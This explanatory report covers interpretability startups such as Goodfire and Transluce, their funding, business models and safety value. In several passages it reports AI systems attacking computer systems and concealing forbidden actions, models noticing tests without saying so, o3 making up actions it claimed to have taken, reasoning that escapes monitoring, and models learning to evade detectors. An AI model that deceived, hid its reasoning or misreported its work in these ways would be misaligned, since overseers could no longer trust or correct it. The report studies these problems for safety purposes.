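# Interpretability startups: business models, funding and the debate over their safety value

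## What is interpretability, and why did Dario Amodei call it urgent?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model works internally, rather than only what it outputs. Researchers in its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse-engineer a model by finding which parts do what and how they combine to produce an answer. The field developed in universities and in the research teams of large AI developers. Since 2024, venture-funded startups, above all Goodfire in San Francisco, have tried to build a business on it, and nonprofit labs such as Transluce also work on it. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several small research organisations wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey of the field's unsolved questions.

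People who worry about AI safety disagree about the commercialization of interpretability. Some expect paying customers to finance tools that will later catch a dangerous model. Others expect customers to pay for more capable models, with safety as a by-product at best. Both arguments appear in outline in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The essay makes the case for interpretability on grounds of both danger and profit.

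### Why a trained model is opaque

Someone can usually explain why an ordinary program did what it did, because a programmer wrote the instructions. In one of Amodei's examples, a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to. A language model instead develops its behavior through training. Developers choose an architecture, meaning the number of layers of arithmetic and the connections between them, and fill it with random numbers called weights. Then they feed it text. The model predicts the next word, and a training algorithm measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After a vast number of repetitions, the predictions are good, and billions of weights have values that no person chose. Amodei cites his co-founder Chris Olah, who likes to say that such systems are grown more than they are built.

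The developer can inspect every one of those weights but has difficulty interpreting them. When a user types a question, the model turns the words into long lists of numbers, which each layer transforms and passes to the next. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A developer can print out all the activations for a given answer and still not know why the model produced one word rather than another.

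### Features, probes and steering

Early researchers hoped that single neurons, the individual positions in those lists, would each stand for something. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found some neurons in image models that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels, and traced how the car neuron detected wheels underneath the car. But most neurons in language models responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. This is possible because a space with 1,000 dimensions, for example, has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore assign a direction to each of many concepts with little confusion between them, as long as few are active at once.

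A feature is such a pattern in the activations, one that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. To find features like it, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. Write *x* for the list of activations at one point in the model. The autoencoder converts *x* into a much longer list of strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them below zero, and then tries to rebuild the original as a sum of fixed patterns:

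x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each *d* is one pattern, *b* is a constant, and *x̂* is the attempted copy. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term penalises a bad copy. The second penalises using many patterns at once, so the autoencoder learns to describe each set of activations with only a few, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Training doesn't specify what the patterns mean, so people or another AI model name each one afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is strong. One pattern, for example, was strong when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge.

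Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so those features would be about 3% of the total, and probably less.

A probe takes fewer resources to build than an autoencoder. To build one for bridges, a researcher would collect activations from passages that mention bridges and passages that do not, then train a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier is often just a weighted sum of the activations, with a "yes" whenever the sum passes a threshold. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task, and describes probes that detect the hacking as it happens. A probe detects only the concept it was trained on, so researchers must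 choose that concept in advance, while an autoencoder may turn up one that no one was looking for.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. In the notation above, the researcher replaces *x* with *x* + α*d*, where *d* is the bridge pattern and α sets the strength. Anthropic did this in 2024 and called the result Golden Gate Claude, a model that brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering shows that changing the pattern changes what the model writes, whereas a probe shows only that information about the bridge is present in the activations. Some features track a concept but have little effect on the output. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict which features will work for steering.

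Features also connect to form what researchers call circuits. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates and triggers "Texas", which together with "capital" triggers "Austin". By April 2025, Anthropic's researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, in models that Amodei expects to contain millions.

### The case from danger

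Amodei traces most worries about AI to its opacity. The most serious is that a model might learn in training to deceive people or seek power. Testing its behaviour is a poor way to find out, because a deceptive model could deceive its testers too. He compares it to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Opacity also prevents people from settling the debate over this danger. Without seeing a model's reasoning, those who are worried can offer only theoretical arguments, which sceptics can dismiss. Amodei says he sympathises with both sides.

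Amodei also attributes the risk of misuse to opacity. Developers train models to refuse help with, for example, biological weapons, but users find "jailbreaks", phrasings that get around the refusal, and developers learn of each one only when somebody stumbles on it. If developers could see what dangerous knowledge a model has and how users could extract it, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically. Amodei briefly adds that opacity makes it harder to judge whether an AI system could be sentient, since a model's own reports may be an artefact of training.

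Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, try to fix the problems and scan it again, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. The second scan is informative only if the test was never used in training, so Amodei advises developers to be very hesitant about training production models on what interpretability tools detect.

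Amodei's evidence that this could work was encouraging but limited. Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This shows that the tools can help an investigator, but Amodei does not say how those teams would have done without them.

Amodei called interpretability urgent because powerful AI might arrive before the field is ready. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching the MRI standard within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how such systems work. He proposed that more researchers join the field, that governments require developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use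 interpretability before a release, and that the United States restrict chip exports to China. The export restrictions would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend letting interpretability catch up. Even a two-year delay from 2027 would last only until 2029, before the early end of his bet. Amodei argues that partial progress would still help, because each advance lets developers find more problems.

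Anthropic set a nearer-term target for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is the most concrete promise in the essay, but Amodei defined neither "reliably" nor "most", so it would be hard to show that Anthropic had clearly missed the target.

### Where the 2027 goal stands

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team explained that it had changed course over the previous year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the old agenda as a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and working out how they interact. Achieving that full understanding has proved difficult. The team now gives more weight to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science of how models think and generalise.

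Part of the reason is that reading what a model writes may be becoming a less effective safeguard. Current models reason in text before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well it can monitor GPT-6 Astra. The other reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models when they acted.

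Those incidents also bear on Amodei's 2025 essay, in which he wrote that nobody had solid real-world evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI. He expected interpretability to be the most likely source of a "smoking gun". The attempted cover-ups are much more than theoretical, though they don't prove a general drive for power. In Lindsey's account, interpretability is used largely to establish causes after something has gone wrong.

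The most promising of the newer tools translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes a set of activations in writing, and the other reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Such a tool ought to describe the activations behind Golden Gate Claude with a sentence about a bridge. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model registered that it was being tested but did not say so. Because training doesn't check whether the descriptions are true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the slow but prudent step of confirming their audit findings by independent methods.

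Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are built on tools of this type. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. With a year left, they are still some way from the 2027 target of reliably detecting most problems. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic wrote that interpretability evidence appears in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In the same entry, it retired the alignment goal under which it had been reporting that progress, while it reconsiders which goals are most effective.

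Anthropic is not the only company to have scaled back its ambitions for interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could tackle directly, measuring progress by experiment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still treats developers' ability to look inside a model as one of the factors that determine whether people lose control of it, but he now also discusses outside evaluators, audits and limits on the speed of development.

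### The case from profit

The 2025 essay also gave investors reasons to take an interest in interpretability. Amodei argued that opacity keeps AI out of some lucrative work in high-stakes finance and safety-critical settings, because developers cannot set firm limits on a model's errors and even a few can do serious harm. He added that the obstacle is sometimes legal, as in mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. He also saw a scientific market, because models predict the behaviour of DNA and proteins from patterns that biologists cannot understand, and interpretability had begun to make some of those patterns intelligible.

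Anthropic meant to profit from interpretability. Amodei wrote that it would try to use interpretability for "a unique advantage", especially in industries that prize explanations, and told competitors who disliked the prospect to invest more in interpretability themselves. He mentioned in a single sentence that Anthropic was also investing in interpretability startups. Goodfire had announced its Series A, a funding round in which Anthropic invested, a week before the essay, and Amodei thanks Goodfire's Tom McGrath for comments on drafts. The field's most prominent advocate therefore had a financial interest in it, though that doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

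Banks have since shown some of the interest he predicted. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two quantitative analysts at Barclays about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. A bank developing its own method suggests demand for explanations, but not necessarily for a startup's product. Interpretability may be harder to apply to mortgages, because a rejected applicant needs a reason that a regulator will accept, and a list of the model's active features may not qualify.

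### Shares, grants and charters

How an organisation raises money affects which of these two cases it has to serve. Venture equity is money that investors pay a young company in exchange for shares. Investors profit only if they can sell their shares for more than they paid, usually when a larger firm buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. They therefore look for businesses that could grow many times over. A Series A is typically the first large funding round after the initial "seed" money.

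A grant is money that a foundation, government or donor gives for a stated purpose, without taking shares or expecting repayment. The recipient normally has to report to the funder on the work, and must find new money when the grant runs out.

A nonprofit lab is a research organisation with no owners. It can charge for its work and run a surplus, but it cannot distribute profits. It also cannot raise venture equity, because it has no shares to sell.

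A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors have wide discretion over how to balance this purpose against returns. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the directors' duty to do so.

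## How do for-profit interpretability companies make money, and what are investors buying?

Goodfire, a public benefit corporation, funds most of its work with venture equity and does not publish its revenue. Its announcements, the customers it names, and the price OpenAI reportedly considered paying for it in 2026 give only indirect evidence of what investors think they own.

### Three rounds in eighteen months

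Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024. Ho had previously started RippleMatch, a recruiting company where Balsam was the founding engineer, and McGrath had co-founded the interpretability team at DeepMind. Lightspeed Venture Partners led Goodfire's first round, a $7 million seed announced that August (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Goodfire pitched a debugging tool that would let developers look inside a model and edit its behaviour directly, instead of retraining it or repeatedly rewording prompts.

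Menlo Ventures then led the $50 million Series A in April 2025. In February 2026 the venture firm B Capital led a $150 million Series B at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Salesforce's venture arm and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among the investors. Goodfire's funding rounds total $207 million, and it had announced no further round by early December 2026.

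The team was a good part of what these investors bought. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), by partner Deedy Das, lists researchers including Lee Sharkey, an early user of sparse autoencoders on language models, and Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah. It also notes that Ho had taken his last company past $10 million in annual recurring revenue. Das's investment thesis was that AI will be everywhere and that people will not accept black boxes running their lives. This is a forecast of demand, and in 2025 the field had little revenue to test it against.

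### What Anthropic put in

According to Menlo Ventures, the Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic, invested in the 2024 seed round, and Anthropic itself bought shares in the Series A. This explains why accounts differ over whether Anthropic invested directly or through the fund. The public list of seed investors names Menlo but not Anthropic. Menlo describes the Series A purchase as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company.

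Press reports put that direct investment at $1 million. If they are right, Anthropic supplied 2% of the Series A, too little to give it control. Menlo, which is also a large investor in Anthropic, led the round and took a board seat. Anthropic's name was probably worth more to Goodfire than its money. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* includes a statement from Dario Amodei calling the field "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. He made his public case for interpretability a week later. Anthropic is not among the named investors in the Series B, but that list ends with "and others", so it may have invested again.

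### Why a company, and what the charter binds

McGrath left Google in March 2024 and, according to Contrary Research, set out to make interpretability "useful" by starting a company. Ho argues that a company can scale faster than a nonprofit and can raise money beyond the grants that nonprofits compete for. The funding rounds support his point about money, since few philanthropic funders would give $150 million to a two-year-old research group, and Salesforce's venture arm is not a grantmaker.

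The public benefit charter is supposed to hold Goodfire to its mission once that money arrives. Deng describes the mission as "advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems" and adds that Goodfire aims to mitigate catastrophic risks. This wording comes from an announcement, not the charter, but if the legal purpose is similar, it would rule out very little. A developer that pays Goodfire to help train a stronger model will probably understand its model better afterwards, so the contract would serve the stated purpose.

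The legal duties of a public benefit corporation are also light. Most venture-backed American companies incorporate in Delaware. If Goodfire did too, its directors must report to shareholders on its public benefit purpose at least every two years, but they need not publish the report. Shareholders can sue over the balance between purpose and returns only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares. Public benefit status does not cap profits, require the company to publish its research, or bar any class of customer.

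Public benefit corporation status gives directors some freedom in a sale. Directors of an ordinary company who have decided to sell it for cash generally have to seek the best price, but directors of a public benefit corporation may take a lower bid from a buyer who would serve its purpose better. They may also take the highest bid, provided they can say they weighed the purpose.

### What customers get

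Goodfire's first product was Ember, a platform that gives developers programmable access to a model's features. Developers could use it to see which features were active in an answer and to steer the model. In its Series A announcement, Goodfire called Ember its flagship and said it would work with any model. Venture investors like this kind of business best because the company builds the platform once and each additional customer costs little to serve.

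By February 2026, Goodfire's offer had changed. Its Series B announcement does not mention Ember and instead describes a "model design environment" that Goodfire's researchers use themselves and then share with customers. Goodfire says it works "deeply and selectively" with a few design partners, which is closer to contract research than to selling software. Each project needs scarce experts, so revenue can grow only about as fast as the company hires, unless the projects produce tools that later customers can use without much help.

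The environment is meant to let businesses monitor a model in use and change how it behaves. For monitoring, Goodfire built probes on sparse-autoencoder features to find personal information in messages from users of Rakuten, the Japanese e-commerce group. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, so it can cost much less than having a second language model read every message. Goodfire also names Microsoft as a partner but doesn't describe what it delivered. In May 2026 the company announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, which suggests that it is seeking more large corporate customers. Large firms often require this outside audit of security practices before they give a supplier access to their data.

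Goodfire's main evidence for customisation is its own experiment, in which it used interpretability to guide the training of a language model. It reports that hallucinations, the model's made-up answers, fell by half. Companies in medicine, law or finance would have an obvious reason to pay for that reduction. Customisation is also the product that worries some safety researchers most, because training a model on what a detector finds may teach the model to evade the detector.

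The most distinctive work has been in scientific discovery. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit biology lab in California, developed Evo 2, a model trained on DNA roughly as language models are trained on text. Goodfire applied sparse autoencoders to it and found features matching structures that biologists already knew, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding stretches of a gene. Patrick Hsu, an Arc co-founder, says in the Goodfire announcement that the tools also extracted novel biological concepts. The claim about known structures is easier to check, and it gives some reason to trust the method where nobody knows the answer.

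Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for brain disease, had trained a model on epigenetic data, the chemical marks that affect how genes are used. Goodfire examined how the model identified patients with Alzheimer's and found that it relied heavily on the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire describes this as a novel class of biomarkers and the first major discovery in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model. Turning a biomarker into a diagnostic test would need large clinical studies and a regulator's approval, and whoever pays for those will expect much of the profit. Goodfire is also working with the Mayo Clinic on more reliable and clinically relevant models, but the announcement lists no specific finding from that partnership.

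### What the Series B has to earn

If Goodfire was worth $1.25 billion after the round, the new investors' $150 million bought 12% of the company. To triple their money, they need their shares to be worth $450 million, which means the whole company must be worth $3.75 billion. If Goodfire was worth $1.25 billion before the new money came in, they bought 10.7% of a $1.4 billion company, which would have to reach $4.2 billion.

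If Goodfire sold another 15% of itself to new investors in a later round, a 12% holding would shrink to 10.2%, and the same threefold return would require a valuation of about $4.4 billion instead of $3.75 billion. If buyers valued the company at ten times annual revenue, even $3.75 billion would require sales of $375 million a year. Reaching that would take a great many monitoring contracts, or even more research partnerships with nonprofits and hospitals.

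Smaller companies can triple their investors' money at lower valuations. Resect AI, based in Washougal, Washington, came out of stealth in September 2026 with $25 million (Schlosser, 2026, *Startup takes on AI hallucinations with $25M*). It concentrates on hallucinations, one of the problems Goodfire works on. Its valuation is not public, but if its investors also received 12%, the company would be worth about $208 million, and they would triple their money at $625 million. One product that sells well to businesses might be enough to reach that value, whereas Goodfire's investors need a much larger market or a very rich buyer for the same return.

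### The February 2026 dispute

In the month of the Series B, commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued over where profits on this scale could come from. Some inferred that Goodfire would eventually sell to the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most advanced models, and that the labs would use its methods in training. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubted this because he counted only about five possible buyers and guessed they might pay at most $25 million for the know-how. McGrath said such sales were not the plan.

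Nanda's numbers make the inference look weak. Even if each of the five paid the full $25 million, the total would be $125 million, less than Goodfire had just raised. They would probably pay only once, since a lab that has learned a technique doesn't need to buy it again, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have strong interpretability teams of their own. But the estimate covers only know-how. A tool that labs used in every training run could bring in money repeatedly. If it cut the cost of a $1 billion run by 5%, it would save $50 million each time. Nobody has shown that Goodfire's tools can do this, but an investor could reasonably pay something for the chance that they will.

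Goodfire's public statements are consistent with the commenters' reading. In 2025 the company promised "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers". In 2026 it said it was starting to put more energy into training and invited partners building "high-stakes or frontier systems". Three weeks after the Series B, it published work on collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, a size few organisations train. In June it published a method for predicting what a model will learn from a dataset before training begins.

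None of this contradicts McGrath. Open-weight models with a trillion parameters exist, and a bank or hospital that adapts one might want the same tools. "Frontier" can also describe a model of DNA. The documents show that the company wants to sell training methods and has not ruled out selling them to the frontier labs, but not that it has done so or that its plans depend on it.

### OpenAI's interest

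The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, and that its leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with the startup several times in 2026. The talks took place while OpenAI's staff were scrambling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire*, relayed the report on 16 November. On the same day, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire among four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from within. Neither company had announced an acquisition by early December.

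At $5 billion, a 12% holding would be worth $600 million, and the Series B investors would have made four times their money in less than a year, whatever Goodfire's sales were. Investors can profit without the company earning $375 million a year if one buyer thinks owning it is worth more than its revenue implies.

The report makes Nanda's estimate a less credible guide to Goodfire's value, since $5 billion is 200 times his ceiling. But his ceiling covered only know-how, and an acquirer would also get the staff and software and prevent rivals from buying them. He also wrote before the summer's breaches, which gave OpenAI an urgent reason to want such staff. Exploring a $5 billion price also doesn't commit anyone to paying it.

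McGrath's statement holds up better, because the reported motive was to find out why models had misbehaved, which is the kind of work safety advocates hope interpretability companies will do. But a statement about Goodfire's plans would not bind a new owner. OpenAI could have bought the company to investigate breaches and then used the same team to improve its training, and the investors would have received the same price either way. The commenters were right that the big money might come from a frontier lab, but their claim that the lab would be paying for help with training remains unproven.

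### Cammarata's claim that networks are "already clean"

The talks covered a partnership as well as a purchase. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had praised Goodfire in its seed announcement and later joined the company. Cammarata's 26,000-word 2026 essay disputes the account of superposition that underlies much of the field, including the use of sparse autoencoders.

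If superposition is the right explanation, researchers can learn almost nothing about a neuron's job from the list of things that activate it, and they have to untangle the network before they can study it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for this. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years it was a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. He uses the term "recursive generalization" for the general pattern, in which a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs have something in common. If he is right, researchers can study the network directly.

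His best evidence concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had once found almost no interpretable neurons. He blames that result on flaws in the architecture and weak tools. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also says that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

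MIT Technology Review covered the reaction to the essay in October 2026. According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models.

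Hilton's and Cammarata's figures may measure different things, which would explain why they seem incompatible. A researcher can say what makes a neuron fire without knowing how billions of neurons' responses combine to produce a plan or a lie. The InceptionV1 result is striking, though it covers only one layer of a small image model, and it makes the old cat-and-car example much weaker evidence for superposition. The hypothesis needs independent tests on large language models, above all tests of whether reading the neurons lets people predict what a model will do.

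Anyone can read the essay, so if Cammarata is right, a prospective buyer such as OpenAI could have its own researchers start studying neurons directly without buying Goodfire, and some of Goodfire's expertise in sparse autoencoders would lose its value. Buying the company would still bring OpenAI Cammarata and his colleagues, and save the months another team would need to catch up with them.

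## How are nonprofit labs funded, and what does their structure change?

A nonprofit lab has no shares to sell, so it relies on donations, grants and income from its work. The main example in this field is Transluce. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads an AI safety group at UC Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann of MIT launched it in October 2024.

Transluce argued in its launch letter that companies cannot be the primary judges of their own AI's safety, because that judgement conflicts with their commercial priorities. It proposed to build tools for understanding AI, release them openly and try them first on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once outsiders had checked the tools, Transluce would help AI developers and governments bring their private assessments up to the same standard.

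One reader of the letter used Transluce's free interface to find out why one of Meta's open-weight Llama models counted no r's in "berry". The active neurons included clusters related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly counted two. This is a single anecdote about a trivial error, but the reader needed no contract or help from Transluce's staff.

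Another reader saw a drawback in openness, because a developer that has the test can keep adjusting a model until it passes, whereas an evaluator that runs the test as a service at least knows how many attempts the developer made. Amodei advises against training on interpretability tools for a similar reason. Transluce could publish its methods and keep some test cases private, but outsiders would then have to trust Transluce about those cases.

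### What Transluce raises and spends

In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, Transluce set a fundraising target of $11 million for the year and hoped to raise $2 million of it through the site. The appeal is undated, but supporters commented on it around the end of 2025, so the target is probably for 2025 or 2026. Goodfire's Series B was more than 13 times as large as that target.

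Transluce planned to spend about 60% of the money, or $6.6 million if it raised its full target, on expanding its existing research. That would have to cover new engineers, an infrastructure team and a tenfold increase in the computing budget. Another 15% would go to evaluating new models and urgent public risks, such as dangers to children and users' mental health. The rest would go to standards for evaluators and advice to governments (10%), new lines of research (10%) and overheads (5%).

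Transluce's most prominent product is Docent, which uses AI to search AI agents' transcripts for strange or unwanted behaviour, because agents produce more transcripts than people can read. According to Transluce, more than 25 organisations have used it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, government evaluators and the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. Docent also contributed to the safety analysis of Claude 4 before the model's release.

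Docent mainly analyzes what agents write and do, so it is not strictly an interpretability tool. Transluce also studies models' internals. It has published written descriptions of individual neurons, which users have downloaded more than 12,000 times, and has trained models to describe what their own activations mean. In a comment supporting the appeal, Neel Nanda credited the lab with arguing that researchers can find circuits using ordinary neurons, without more elaborate tools. Cammarata later took a similar position at Goodfire.

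### The argument for donations

About 20% of Transluce's funding was earned revenue when it made the appeal. It told donors that their money would subsidise public service work and let it put the public interest first "even when commercial incentives diverge". Release evaluations and governance work are plausible examples, since few customers would pay for a public report on somebody else's model or for advice to governments. Transluce planned to spend about $2.75 million on them if it raised its full target.

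Transluce had access to OpenAI's o3 model before its release and found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. Transluce published the finding, and says its report had more views on social media than the official release of o3. A contractor might not have been free to publish it. OpenAI still chose Transluce for another assessment in 2026, so the criticism did not end Transluce's access, at least in this case.

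But Transluce also asked donors for enough time to turn its earned revenue into "a sustainable business". If it succeeds, it will depend more on customers, and the AI developers that already use Docent are obvious candidates. Transluce's appeal doesn't break down its existing revenue by customer. A nonprofit has no shareholders pressing it to grow, but its managers can still worry about losing a large client. The argument for donations is therefore strongest if they continue after the business can support itself. If they were only start-up money, Transluce would face much the same commercial pressures as a company with patient owners.

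Transluce said its most likely failure would be moderate success without doing enough to "move the needle". If it built a useful tool with a few dozen regular users, it could still justify an $11 million budget to donors, but that result would not satisfy Goodfire's investors.

### Grants for people and projects

Much of the philanthropic money for interpretability has gone to small research groups. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now named Coefficient Giving, recommended $116,072 for a postdoctoral position. The grant paid for Sam Marks to work in David Bau's lab, according to Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The funder also recommended two larger two-year grants for Bau's research on language models, one of $562,128 and another, in 2024, of $1,095,017.

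Open Philanthropy recommended another $737,000 over two years for work led by Atticus Geiger at the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group. The money was for research, open-source course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentorship programme. Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning, to AI models, received two grants totalling $1,557,000 for operating expenses.

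These six grants total about $4.1 million, less than 3% of Goodfire's Series B. They also paid for things a startup would have little reason to fund. Free course materials help competitors as much as they help whoever wrote them, and a mentored student may go on to work anywhere, but a grantmaker can count both as successes.

This arrangement is vulnerable because one funder recommended all six grants. If its staff lost interest in interpretability, or came to favour one approach, three research groups could lose support at about the same time. A company can also lose its investors' confidence, but Goodfire has raised money from several venture firms and can look for customers. A university lab that studies basic questions has fewer other sources of money.

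A grant can also help start a company. In April 2023, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's grantmaking team awarded Jessica Rumbelow $195,000 through an older fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (AI Risk Mitigation Fund, *Jessica Rumbelow*). Rumbelow proposed to automate interpretability methods so that they would work on many kinds of model, and to develop commercial applications that would pay for long-term research. She later launched Leap Laboratories, an AI startup.

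The grantmakers knew about the commercial plan, so Leap did not abandon a nonprofit mission after taking the money. Their grant was a fraction of the size of Goodfire's $7 million seed round, but they took an early risk and received no shares. If Leap becomes valuable, the fund will have no share of the profit to spend on other research. It also cannot vote as a shareholder if the company drifts away from safety.

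### Why evaluators want to work inside the labs

Transluce also takes part in OpenAI's embedded assessments, the programme that Goodfire joined in November 2026. The programme gives outside researchers access to models and records that the public cannot see. The other two participants are METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers.

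Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent pre-release evaluations of early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Outside groups tested GPT-5 for deception, scheming and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, among other things. OpenAI treats such tests as a supplement to its own.

By September 2026, Apollo Research considered this kind of testing inadequate. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. In that incident, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the developer's own systems long before release. The danger also depends on factors that tests of the model alone cannot measure, such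 as whether the developer's monitors cover every use of it. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

This argument is especially strong for interpretability, because an outsider who can only send prompts to a model cannot inspect its activations. But the need for access makes independent evaluators dependent on the companies they evaluate, since donors cannot buy access to unreleased models such as OpenAI's.

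After details of the Hugging Face attack emerged, Anthropic said it would set up a programme for embedded evaluators. Altman then promised in September that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stated aim is to give the public a clearer view of how labs evaluate and manage risks. Altman said outside opinions on safety work would become increasingly important.

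### Transluce's terms

Transluce's pilot was due to begin in early December and last six weeks. Transluce staff are to work at OpenAI's offices and judge how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the staff may use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They may also read selected tests, a large number of transcripts, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

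OpenAI does not pay Transluce or its staff for reviewing OpenAI's safety tests. It does cover the computing costs, which is useful because computing is expensive, and it provides devices and a workspace. The salaries have to come from elsewhere, so Transluce's donors are in effect helping to pay for the review. This means Transluce doesn't have to please a paying client, but it also limits how many such reviews Transluce can afford.

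Transluce controls what its report concludes. OpenAI receives the report before publication and may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also publish what extra access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard it helped create for evaluators' access, transparency and independence.

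A stricter rule bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. This may matter more than the redactions, because one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators is that a model can become dangerous before release. If OpenAI's tests missed deception in an unreleased model but caught it in an older, public one, Transluce could publish only the result about the public model.

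The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The committee may well act on what it learns, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether it did.

### Goodfire's terms

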